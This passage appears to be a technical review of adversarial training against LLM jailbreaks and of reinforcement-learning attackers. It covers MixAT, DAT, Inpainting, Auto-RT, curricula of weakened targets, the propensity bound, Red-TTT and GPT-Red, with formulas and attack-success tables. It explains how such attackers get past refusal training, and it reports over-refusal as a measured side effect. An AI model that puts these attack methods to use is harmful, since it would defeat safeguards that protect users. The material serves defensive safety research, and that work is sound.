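R2D2, CAT and the circuit-breaker models resist optimised suffixes much better than they resist rewording. Papers from 2023 and 2024 reported that a model may answer a harmful request after a change as simple as translating it into a language with little training data or putting it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, take these failures as a sign that adversarial training misses something basic, since the same model may refuse a far more elaborate attack string.

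Two methods try to fix this by training on more varied prompts. MixAT, from May 2025, uses requests rephrased in many persuasive styles. Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues published in February 2026, uses prompts written by a different kind of language model. (Their paper is separate from *Red-TTT*, whose first author is also called Hu.)

### MixAT: perturbing rephrased requests

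CAT searches a small ball around the embeddings of a plain harmful request. A persuasive rewrite of that request lies outside the ball, so CAT never trains on it. Training on the rewrites alone, as PAP-AT does, leaves the model open to suffixes. *MIXAT* combines the two by moving the ball, so that the search starts from a rewrite:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\mathrm{MixAT}}(x)=\big\{\,x'+\delta\;\big|\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\big\}$$

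Here $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rephrasings of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is a change to the embeddings no larger than $\epsilon$. Each training batch starts from rephrased requests with probability $\alpha$, the mixing parameter (0.5 by default), and from plain requests otherwise. Another language model writes the rephrasings using the 40 PAP strategies, which costs less than a dollar per run. The rest of the method follows CAT.

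The table gives results on 40 HarmBench requests. DualAT, a simpler mixture that *MIXAT* tested as a control, alternates between rephrased requests without perturbations and plain requests with them.

| Version of Zephyr-7B (ASR in %) | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one of seven attacks | XSTest questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 65 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, released model | 40 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 5 | 70 | 50.8 |
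| DualAT | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

At least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 6 of the 40 requests against MixAT (a worst-case ASR of 15%), compared with 28 against CAT and 31 against R2D2. GCG succeeded on five of the six. PAIR and TAP succeeded on none, even though MixAT didn't train on either, so resistance to one kind of rewording carried over to others.

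The comparison with DualAT suggests that it matters whether rewrites and perturbations are combined in the same prompt, not only whether training includes both. *MIXAT* repeated the comparison for nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, and MixAT had the lower worst-case ASR in eight. The paper attributes this to perturbed rewrites lying further from the original request than prompts with either change alone, so that training covers a wider range of inputs. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from comparing six versions of a single request.

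Updating the perturbations as the model changes also matters. When the program generated all the attacks in advance, against the untrained model, worst-case ASR rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B.

Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training halved the worst-case ASR again, even with only 100 GCG steps per suffix instead of the usual 500. But it raised the estimated cost of a training run from about $11 for plain MixAT to $80. CAT costs more than plain MixAT, at $20, because it trains for more steps.

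### How far the MixAT result holds

The gap between 15% and 70% is somewhat inflated because the 70% comes from CAT's worst run. *MIXAT* ran the attacks three times against each model. Worst-case ASR was 12.5, 17.5 and 15% for MixAT (15% on average) and 70, 40 and 55% for CAT (55% on average). A larger test on 240 requests, without GCG, gave 6.7% for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT, so the small sample doesn't explain MixAT's lead.

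The XSTest score is much less stable. Three MixAT models that differed only in their random seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless questions, with identical worst-case ASRs. Zephyr is also the most favourable case. MixAT versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered about 40% of the questions, whereas the original models answered 98% or more. On Llama 3, the released LAT model answered more questions than the MixAT model (63.6%) but had a higher worst-case ASR (40%, compared with 25% for MixAT).

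With $\alpha=1$, so that every perturbation started from a rewrite, the Zephyr model did better than with the default on both XSTest and worst-case ASR. It answered 93.6% of XSTest and had a worst-case ASR of 12.5%. But plain requests and old human-written jailbreaks worked slightly more often, which is why *MIXAT* prefers 0.5. Because XSTest scores vary so much between seeds, the single run at $\alpha=1$ justifies little more than repeating the experiment.

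MixAT's robustness also depends on the base model. Worst-case ASR was 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B and 12.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but 52.5% on Mistral-7B, where GCG alone succeeded on 40% of requests. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 8% of the time on the MixAT version of Llama 3, but never on the CAT and LAT versions.

### DAT: two sources of error

Hu and colleagues start from the difference between the data a developer trains on and the prompts that people might write. They define two risks:

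$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{emp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

The robust loss $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the loss under the worst perturbation of the prompt $x$. The first risk averages this loss over a finite training set $\mathcal{D}$, and the second averages it over $q$, the true distribution of prompts and replies in natural language. Training minimises the first risk, but the model's robustness in deployment depends on the second.

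A model can fail because the search didn't find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, which is an optimisation error, or because the training set contained nothing like a prompt that someone later writes, which is a coverage error. For example, a developer who trains only on requests in the present tense hasn't covered ordinary requests in the past tense, however thorough the search around each training prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that R2D2's successors focused on the search and neglected coverage.

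They draw a matching distinction between model-specific and data-specific prompts. A model-specific prompt exploits the quirks of one model, as a GCG suffix usually does. A data-specific prompt tends to precede harmful text in natural language, so it should work on many models that learned from similar data. The distinction isn't sharp, because GCG suffixes can also transfer between models. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) optimised GCG suffixes on Llama 3 8B and tried them on other models. The suffixes succeeded on 72% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B but on none against the LAT version of Llama 3.

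MixAT's 40 persuasion strategies probably cover only a small part of what people could write. This seems a more likely reason for its later failures than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is that it trained on model-specific attacks such as GCG. Most of MixAT's variety comes from persuasive rewrites, which are natural text that nobody optimised against a particular model.

### Where the training prompts come from

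A diffusion language model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can start from a reply and generate prompts that might have led to it. Lüdke and colleagues had used this ability for an attack called Inpainting, and DAT uses it to produce training data.

Hu and colleagues used LLaDA, a diffusion model, to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. They tried the prompts on the model they were about to train and kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful replies, 1,600 in all. LLaDA's prompts were much more varied than those from GCG or Best-of-N.

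Training then runs CAT's embedding attack on these prompts. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{harm}},\;x\sim p^{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $y$ is a harmful reply from the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{harm}}$, $p^{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the diffusion model and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a refusal. The expectation deals with coverage and the maximum with the search. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on UltraChat conversations. DAT sets practically no limit on the size of $\delta$ and controls the attack through the number of gradient steps, 20 for Llama 3 and 40 for Qwen.

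### The bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk under generated prompts can stand in for the true risk if the generator is good enough. Suppose that the robust loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, and that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q(y)}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p^{\mathrm{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\le\eta$$

Then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\eta$$

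$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the risk when the prompts come from the diffusion model. Both risks in the bound are averages over $\tilde q(y)$, the true distribution of harmful replies. TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

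The assumption is that the diffusion model's prompts closely match those that precede harmful replies. The bound's usefulness depends on $\eta$, which nobody has measured. Two risks between $-M$ and $M$ cannot differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only when $\eta$ is well below 1.

DAT as trained also departs from the theorem. The proof covers prompts drawn at random from the diffusion model, but DAT keeps only the most effective 16 in 1,000. It also assumes that replies come from the full range of harmful text, while DAT uses replies for 100 behaviours. Finally, log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the cap $M$ requires clipping the loss. Hu and colleagues removed CAT's cut-offs because the model became more robust without them. The theorem therefore explains why a better generator ought to help, but doesn't guarantee anything about the finished models.

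### Results on five attacks

The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench. PAIR had 20 attempts at each request, and Best-of-N and Inpainting had about 1,000. In the column for repeated requests, the attacker sends the unaltered request and samples 1,000 replies. The MixAT model tested was the version trained with GCG.

| Version of Llama 3 8B (ASR in %) | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated plain request | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest questions answered (%) |
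|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT's worst-case ASR of 36% is less than half of MixAT's, the next best. On Qwen2.5-14B the lead is larger, with 18% for DAT, 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT. (MixAT's 77% here against 15% for the same Llama 3 model in its own paper is mostly due to the different attacks.)

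The row for diffusion prompts only is an ablation that removes the perturbations and trains on the generated prompts as they are. This cut Inpainting's success from 98% to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%. CAT alone stopped Best-of-N completely but barely reduced Inpainting's success. The full method combines the strengths of both, as the two-error analysis predicts.

Another ablation varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. Inpainting's success fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 least effective prompts of each 1,000, and Inpainting succeeded against it 61% of the time, more often than against the model trained on one good prompt per behaviour.

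They conclude that training needs data-specific prompts. But the bad prompts failed even against a model with no extra defence, so the experiment shows only that a developer should train on attacks that work. Training on equally effective prompts from another source, such as PAIR, would have better tested whether the diffusion model is special.

### How much of the gain is general

DAT's advantage in the table comes almost entirely from the Inpainting column. For LAT, CAT and MixAT, the worst-case ASR equals the Inpainting ASR. On the other four attacks, MixAT looks slightly better than DAT, with a highest ASR of 4% compared with DAT's 8%.

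Inpainting is also the attack that DAT trains against. LLaDA is the only diffusion model the paper lists, so it apparently supplied both the training prompts and the test prompts. Three of the researchers had also helped develop the attack. The test used different harmful requests from those in training, which rules out simple memorising. But a model that had learned to recognise LLaDA's style of prompt would get the same low score as one that had learned to resist natural rewording in general. R2D2's score against GCG raised the same problem. Lüdke and colleagues say that training on a diffusion model's prompts weakens Inpainting, as their analysis predicts.

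CAT and DAT use the same embedding attack, so comparing them on the remaining attacks is a fairer way to measure what the diffusion prompts add. On Llama 3, the prompts add almost nothing. PAIR's success rate falls from 13% with CAT to 8% with DAT, but GCG's rises from 4% to 8%. On Qwen, PAIR falls from 14% to 0% and Best-of-N from 11% to 2%, which looks like a more general benefit.

The ablations on prompt count and prompt quality can't settle the question because they measure only Inpainting. Neither paper tested the failures that Hu and colleagues began with, translated requests and requests with only the tense changed, so it is unknown whether the models now resist them.

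Even so, resistance to Inpainting is worth having. Using 2,000 prompts per request, Lüdke and colleagues succeeded on 98% of requests against the LAT version of Llama 3, 100% against the circuit-breaker version and 88% against MixAT. No other attack exceeded 2% against MixAT. With just 100 prompts per request, they succeeded on 53% against OpenAI's GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, compared with 13% for Best-of-N. The prompts also read much like normal text, so a gibberish filter would miss them.

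Inpainting is strong partly because it tries many prompts per request. If each prompt independently has a chance $a$ of working, the chance that at least one of $N$ works is $1-(1-a)^N$. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per prompt, an attacker with 1,024 prompts has a 64% chance of success. A robust model can therefore refuse nearly every prompt and still fail this test on most requests, which makes DAT's 32% more impressive.

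But Inpainting sends the same prompts to every model without using the target's replies, so it isn't an adaptive attack. An attacker that learns from those replies, such as IHO from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, might find the prompts that LLaDA rarely generates on its own.

### A retest of the released models

In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (October 2026) tested the released DAT models with their own implementation of the same five attacks. They were introducing a rival method, but they ran the same attacks on every model, including undefended ones.

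| Released model (ASR in %, DAT paper → retest) | PAIR | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30 → 70 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| with LAT | 15 → 56 | 94 → 92 | 94 → 96 |
| with circuit breakers | 9 → 48 | 92 → 92 | 94 → 98 |
| with DAT | 8 → 38 | 32 → 15 | 36 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45 → 92 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| with DAT | 0 → 35 | 14 → 11 | 18 → 44 |

The retest confirms that DAT does far better than LAT or circuit breakers on this set of attacks. But PAIR succeeded much more often against every model than before, and it replaced Inpainting as the main threat to DAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say only that their version of PAIR was stronger. PAIR's settings can affect which requests it breaks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) varied its template and search depth against two models, and found that the variants together broke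 more requests than the best one did alone.

PAIR rewords requests, so training on a wider range of prompts should help against it. On Llama 3, DAT cut PAIR's success rate from 70% to 38%, while LAT cut it to 56% and circuit breakers to 48%. DAT's advantage was much larger against Inpainting, which succeeded 15% of the time against DAT and 92% against each of the other two. On Qwen, PAIR's success rate against DAT had been zero, the best sign of a general benefit, but it rose to 35% in the retest. The retest included neither CAT nor MixAT, so it can't show how much of DAT's resistance to PAIR comes from the diffusion prompts, or whether MixAT's rewrites would have done better.

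### One refusal for everything

DAT barely changed MMLU scores, which went from 63.8% to 63.9% on Llama 3 and from 78.9% to 77.3% on Qwen. It had a much larger effect on compliance with the harmless questions in XSTest, which fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama 3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen. The diffusion prompts don't seem to be responsible for the drop on Llama 3, since CAT also scored 46.4% there. On Qwen, CAT answered 54.4% of the questions and MixAT 38.8%.

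Akhondzadeh and colleagues broke down the refusals of DAT's Qwen model by question type, with 25 questions of each type. The model refused 88% of questions that mention something dangerous in a safe context, compared with 12% for the original model. It refused 76% of requests for definitions, while the original model refused none. It refused only 20% of questions using words that have a second, harmless meaning.

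The DAT-trained model also refuses in nearly the same way every time. Of 100,000 sampled replies to harmful requests, 99.66% were word for word the same, while the original Qwen model's replies were almost all different. DAT made the model's stock refusal more likely than before and every other refusal tested less likely, which suggests that it taught the model to produce one sentence more than it taught the model to decline.

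This matters if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer. After eight tokens of a compliant opening, the Qwen model no longer refused outright. It sometimes complied, but mostly it stopped or repeated itself, much like the circuit-breaker model, which had produced gibberish. The DAT-trained Llama 3 model still refused 16% of the time and complied 9% of the time, and most of its other answers were broken. Broken answers are no use to an attacker, but they are a poor way for a chatbot to fail.

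The rival method, adversarial self-distillation, replaces the stock sentence with a more varied training target. The model under attack learns to match its own predictions for the plain request. This brought worst-case ASR down to 8% on Llama 3 and 14% on Qwen. But its training included all five test attacks for Llama 3, and all except the repeated plain request for Qwen, so the doubt about DAT and Inpainting applies to it even more widely. Its Qwen model also answered only 31.2% of XSTest.

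Akhondzadeh and colleagues also applied their method to a version of Qwen already trained with DAT. On the training requests, PAIR produced 130 of the 144 successful attacks against that model, so the extra training mainly addressed the weakness to PAIR that remained after DAT. After two rounds, worst-case ASR fell from 44% to 1%, and the share of XSTest questions the model answered fell from 50% to 35%.

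## Training an attacker when the target almost always refuses

Inpainting and Best-of-N don't adapt their prompts to the target's answers. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning do, and Nasr and colleagues used one to beat circuit breakers on every request. But a robust target may refuse every prompt in a batch, in which case the attacker gets no reward and learns nothing. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains attackers to write prompt injections, calls sparse reward the central obstacle.

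### How often a batch teaches the attacker anything

Suppose that each prompt succeeds with probability $s$ and that a batch has $K$ prompts. The attacker learns only from batches that contain both successes and failures. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) gives the probability of such a batch, which for a single task is

$$\Lambda_K=1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

If a target gives in to one prompt in 10,000, the chance that all 64 prompts in a batch fail is $0.9999^{64}$, or about 99.4%. The chance that all 64 succeed is negligible, so the attacker learns from only 0.6% of batches. On average, it would need about 157 batches, or 10,000 prompts, to reach the first useful one.

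That batch would probably contain a single success. Under the weighting rule from the first section, the successful prompt gets a weight of about 7.9 and each of the others about −0.13. The attacker then shifts strongly towards that prompt, including any features that had nothing to do with its success.

Larger batches don't solve the problem. With 256 prompts, 2.5% of batches contain a success, but each batch takes four times as much compute. Raising the success rate helps far more, because at one success in 100 prompts, 47% of batches of 64 contain a success. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker on tasks that it calls extremely difficult, where an untrained attacker succeeded 1.7% of the time. At that rate, about two thirds of batches of 64 would contain a success, so the reward was not very sparse by this measure. After training, the attacker succeeded 67.0% of the time.

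The attacker may itself refuse to write any jailbreak prompts, because it is usually a chat model with its own safety training. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) often saw direct training stall for this reason, so they began those runs with an attacker that was already willing to write the prompts.

### Credit for partial success

One remedy is to score failed attacks by how close they came to succeeding. *Red-TTT*, by Hu and colleagues (not the group behind DAT), rewards the attacker using the HarmBench judge's estimated probability of success instead of its verdict. It adds a score for how specific and convincing the reply is, discounted if the prompt has drifted from the original request, and a small reward for any engagement with the request. Two failed prompts can then earn different rewards. In one test, removing the judge's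 probability lowered the attack success rate from 66% to 46%, and removing only the engagement reward lowered it to 54%.

In *Learning to Inject*, a second model compares each new attempt with the best so far and judges which is more likely to work. This gives the attacker a training signal even while every attempt fails, but the signal comes from the second model's judgment rather than the target's behaviour.

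Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted this method and then switched the comparisons off. They found that successes became frequent enough after about 200 training steps, and that the comparisons had encouraged different prompts more than successful ones. But they also gave their attacker hand-written examples of a kind that already succeeded more than 80% of the time, so it had an easier start than the attacker in the worked example.

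Any graded score also gives the attacker more chances to please the judge without producing a real jailbreak.

### Easier versions of the target

Another remedy is to train the attacker against a weakened copy of the target. Auto-RT, by Liu and colleagues, sends each prompt to both models. The reward is 0 if the weakened copy gives a safe answer, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful one, and 2 if both do. An attacker that has never got a harmful answer from the real target can still raise its reward from 0 to 1.

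Training an attacker on a weakened copy of the target works only if the copy has the same weaknesses as the target. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that failed on the copy mostly failed on the target too. They also made a series of progressively weaker copies. Beyond some point, prompts that had worked on one copy began to fail on a weaker one, which suggests that the weakening had damaged the model in general. The best attackers were trained on the last copy before these inconsistencies increased sharply.

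Auto-RT also stops a trial early if the strategy repeats an earlier one or the prompt no longer matches the request. This prevents the attacker from earning reward for variety instead of for eliciting harmful replies. The table shows what each part adds.

| Target (ASR in %, Liu and colleagues) | Plain reinforcement learning | With early stopping | With weakened copy | With both (Auto-RT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
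| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2 | 7.4 | 25.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| R2D2 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 12.5 |

On Gemma 2 2B, using the weakened copy quadrupled the success rate, and adding early stopping nearly doubled it again. On Llama 3 8B, neither made much difference. Llama 2 13B started with the lowest success rate and still improved fivefold, so a low starting rate doesn't explain the Llama 3 result. Perhaps the copy of Llama 3 was a poor guide to the original's weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't test that.

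Burzyński and colleagues use a sequence of copies, which they call a Curriculum of Models. Training starts against a version of the target that rarely refuses. When the average score of a batch reaches a threshold, the attacker moves on to a slightly stricter version, and it finishes against the original. The aim is to keep $s$ well above zero throughout, so that most batches contain something to learn from. (A target that is itself learning also gets harder as training goes on, but nobody sets its pace to suit the attacker.)

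The steps have to be small enough. With two steps between the weakest version and the original, all three training runs reached the original and then failed against it. With five steps the runs succeeded consistently, and ten worked no better. When the threshold for moving on was very low, the attacker advanced before it had mastered a version, and one run in three failed before reaching the original. In a successful run that Burzyński and colleagues examined, the attacker's prompts started as openly adversarial scenarios and became less conspicuous as the target grew stricter.

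### The propensity bound

A third approach keeps the original target as the goal throughout, but estimates how close each prompt comes to success without waiting for a prompt to succeed. Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced this method, called the propensity bound, in 2025 to find rare behaviour of any kind, not only jailbreaks. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, their attackers found ordinary-seeming prompts that sometimes led models to encourage self-harm.

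The method uses a helper model that shows the behaviour readily. The helper answers the attacker's prompt, a judge scores the answer, and the program then calculates how likely the original target would have been to write the same answer. A standard inequality shows why this can work. For a positive score $S$,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[S(y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log S(y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

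where $p$ gives the original target's probabilities for a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $q$ gives the helper's. The left side measures what the attacker wants to raise, the expected score on the real target. The right side never exceeds it, and the program can estimate the right side from the helper's replies alone.

Two prompts might draw the same harmful answer from the helper with the same probability, even though the original target would give that answer once in a million tries to the first prompt and once in a billion to the second. Direct training would almost certainly get a refusal to each prompt and score both zero. The bound scores the first prompt higher by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, so the attacker learns to favor it. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes the result as a smoother reward.

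This requires more access than a chat window gives, because the program has to compute how likely the target is to produce a given text. The curriculum requires access to the target's weights to make the modified versions.

### One behaviour or many

Burzyński and colleagues compared direct training, the curriculum and the propensity bound on two open models with ordinary safety training, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They first trained a separate attacker for each of several hard behaviours. They chose behaviours that an untrained attacker never elicited from the original target in thousands of attempts, but that a weakened version produced readily. This selection resembles the situation in the worked example and guarantees that the curriculum's first stage will work.

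The curriculum had the highest average success on all twelve combinations of behaviour and target. Its success rates ranged from 26% to 61% on gpt-oss-120b and from under 1% to 50% on Gemma, where some runs never succeeded. Direct training and the propensity bound each reached 1% or more on only one combination.

The poor result for the propensity bound surprised Burzyński and colleagues. Many of the attackers trained with it were still refusing to write prompts when training ended. Starting with a willing attacker produced successes in one run out of three, and making the batches four times larger produced none. They also used a different helper model from the one in Transluce's own jailbreak experiments, so the failure may not apply to the original version.

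They then trained each attacker on eight behaviours at once and tested it on 39 others. The table gives the average success rate per attempt on those 39, over three training runs.

| Target (ASR in %) | Direct training | Curriculum | Propensity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0 | 44.2 | 60.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4 | 54.3 | 62.8 |

When there are several behaviours, the ranking reverses and the propensity bound does best on both targets. The choice of method makes a large difference on Gemma but very little on gpt-oss-120b. Two of the three direct runs on Gemma had almost no success, so their average success rate of 7.0% comes almost entirely from the third, which reached about 20%.

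gpt-oss-120b looks eight times easier to jailbreak than Gemma when judged by direct training alone, but the two are almost equal with the propensity bound. The targets therefore differ mainly in how hard it is for an attacker to start learning. A directly trained attacker may have a low success rate because it never learned to attack, even when the target has plenty of weaknesses.

Getting started against gpt-oss-120b is also difficult for some behaviours, since direct training had failed on three of the four hard ones. Burzyński and colleagues suggest, following Chowdhury's group, that a mixed set of behaviours forms a natural curriculum, in which the attacker gets its first rewards from the easier behaviours and applies what it learns to the harder ones. On this account, the attacker could elicit some of the eight training behaviours from gpt-oss-120b early in training, but too few from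 Gemma. This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it by varying the mix of behaviours.

The exact figures depend on the judge, which was gpt-oss-120b. Other judge models agreed with its pass-or-fail verdicts 78% to 90% of the time. They tended to score gpt-oss-120b's own replies lower than it did, so the figures in the second row of the table may be somewhat too high. This doesn't affect the large differences between methods on Gemma.

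An experimental run cost about $50 for one behaviour and $200 for several, so a developer with access to the weights could afford to try more than one method before concluding that a target is robust.

### Learning during the attack

The attackers described so far stop learning before the test begins. *Red-TTT* keeps updating the attacker during the test, while the attacker works on a single request. The attacker writes a small group of prompts, the target answers, and the program adjusts the attacker's weights before the next group. The attacker starts each new request from its original weights, so it can't carry over what it learned from earlier ones.

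Because a single success is enough to break a request, *Red-TTT* also changes how it weights the prompts. The usual rule favours every prompt that scores above average. Hu and colleagues use

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta r_j}}-\frac{1}{n}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of prompt $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompts in the update. As $\beta$ grows over the course of the attack, more of the positive weight goes to the very best prompts. The program also keeps a few of the best earlier prompts and trains on them again, in case the changed attacker would no longer write them.

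Hu and colleagues compared the method with Best-of-N, which draws 120 prompts from the same attacker without updating it. They ran both methods with three starting attackers on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The figures are averages over the three attackers.

| Target (ASR in %) | One attempt | Best-of-N, 120 attempts | *Red-TTT*, 120 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.7 | 63.5 | 76.3 |
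| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3 | 42.8 | 63.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12.8 | 70.2 | 86.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3 | 47.2 | 63.7 |
| Average | 8.5 | 55.9 | 72.4 |

*Red-TTT* did better than Best-of-N in all twelve combinations of attacker and target. The average gain was largest on gpt-oss-20b, the target on which Best-of-N had done worst. Depending on the combination, *Red-TTT* succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests that Best-of-N had failed on. One of the starting attackers, Jailbreak-R1, had already been trained for jailbreaking with reinforcement learning, and updating it during the attack still added 12.5 to 23 points.

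The same HarmBench judge supplied part of the reward and scored the results, so Hu and colleagues rescored the replies from one starting attacker with a Gemini model. *Red-TTT* stayed ahead. A bigger reason for caution is that its advantage depends on several parts working together, with settings that may need changing for another target. In tests with one attacker on Llama 3 8B, the full method scored 66% and Best-of-N 49%. Replacing the new weighting with the usual rule lowered the method's score to 50%, and removing the earlier prompts lowered it to 46%. Dividing the same 120 attempts into fewer rounds gave 46%, and dividing them into more rounds gave 50%.

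These four targets had ordinary safety training but no special training against jailbreaks. Best-of-N succeeded on over 40% of requests against each of them, so a run of 120 prompts often contained a success to learn from. Against a target that complies once in 10,000 prompts, a run of 120 would contain a success only about 1% of the time, and the attacker would depend almost entirely on its graded scores.

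### Trained attackers on ordinary and hardened targets

A few experiments have tested trained attackers on both robust and ordinary models. Liu and colleagues' results are the least favourable to training, since few-shot sampling beat Auto-RT on R2D2 while Auto-RT won on almost every ordinary model. But they then gave each target defences against the first round's strategies and attacked again. On R2D2, few-shot sampling fell from 27.2% to 10.5%, while Auto-RT rose from 12.5% to 41.8%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of further vulnerabilities in R2D2. It's odd that more defences would make a model easier to attack, and they may have interfered with R2D2's original training.

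IHO, the trained attacker from the section on circuit breakers, had a much smaller drop in performance than other attacks when the target changed from ordinary Llama 3 to the robust versions. In both studies, though, the trained attacker still did worse on the robust models at first.

Shah and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they trained a new attacker for each target. They took five open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and hardened each with two methods. Both methods pair a plain harmful request with a reworded version that had worked as a jailbreak. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model to have the same activations for both versions just before it starts to reply, while Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) trains it to write the same reply to both. Each method used only about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless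 prompts.

The attackers received graded scores, examples of earlier jailbreaks and a history of their own attempts. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the five undefended models but hardly ever against three of the five ACT models. BCT also lowered their success, but much less reliably than ACT, even though it had looked nearly as good against fixed attacks. The ACT models' MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the originals, but MMLU can miss over-refusal, as it did for R2D2.

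Such a large gap between versions of the same model is good evidence that ACT makes a target harder for this attacker, but weaker evidence that the three models are robust, because direct training also produced runs with almost no success on Gemma 4 31B, which the propensity bound then jailbroke 60% of the time. In a parallel experiment on prompt injection, Shah and colleagues based the length of training on how long attackers took to level off against undefended models. That may be too short when attackers rarely earn a reward.

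A curriculum or the propensity bound could help show whether an attack failed because the target is robust or because the attacker never started learning. Shah and colleagues used neither in their attacks, and they say their defences may still fail against attacks they didn't test, such as gradient-based ones.

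## GPT-Red and GPT-5.6: attacker and defender trained together

R2D2's training kept adjusting its attack prompts as the model changed, but GCG, the search method that produced them, stayed the same. In self-play, the attacker is itself a language model, and it and the defender train against each other. The largest documented example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and used to harden its GPT-5.6 models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training the attacker took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published training run devoted to safety.

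GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in something a model reads. It also trained on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, though less, according to Wallace and colleagues. Most of its results therefore concern whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, and only a few concern whether it refuses harmful requests.

The project starts from a finding by Nasr and colleagues that models trained on a fixed collection of attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. (Nasr also worked on GPT-Red.) People can't write new attacks fast enough to supply a large training run, so OpenAI trained a model to write them.

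### What the attacker can change

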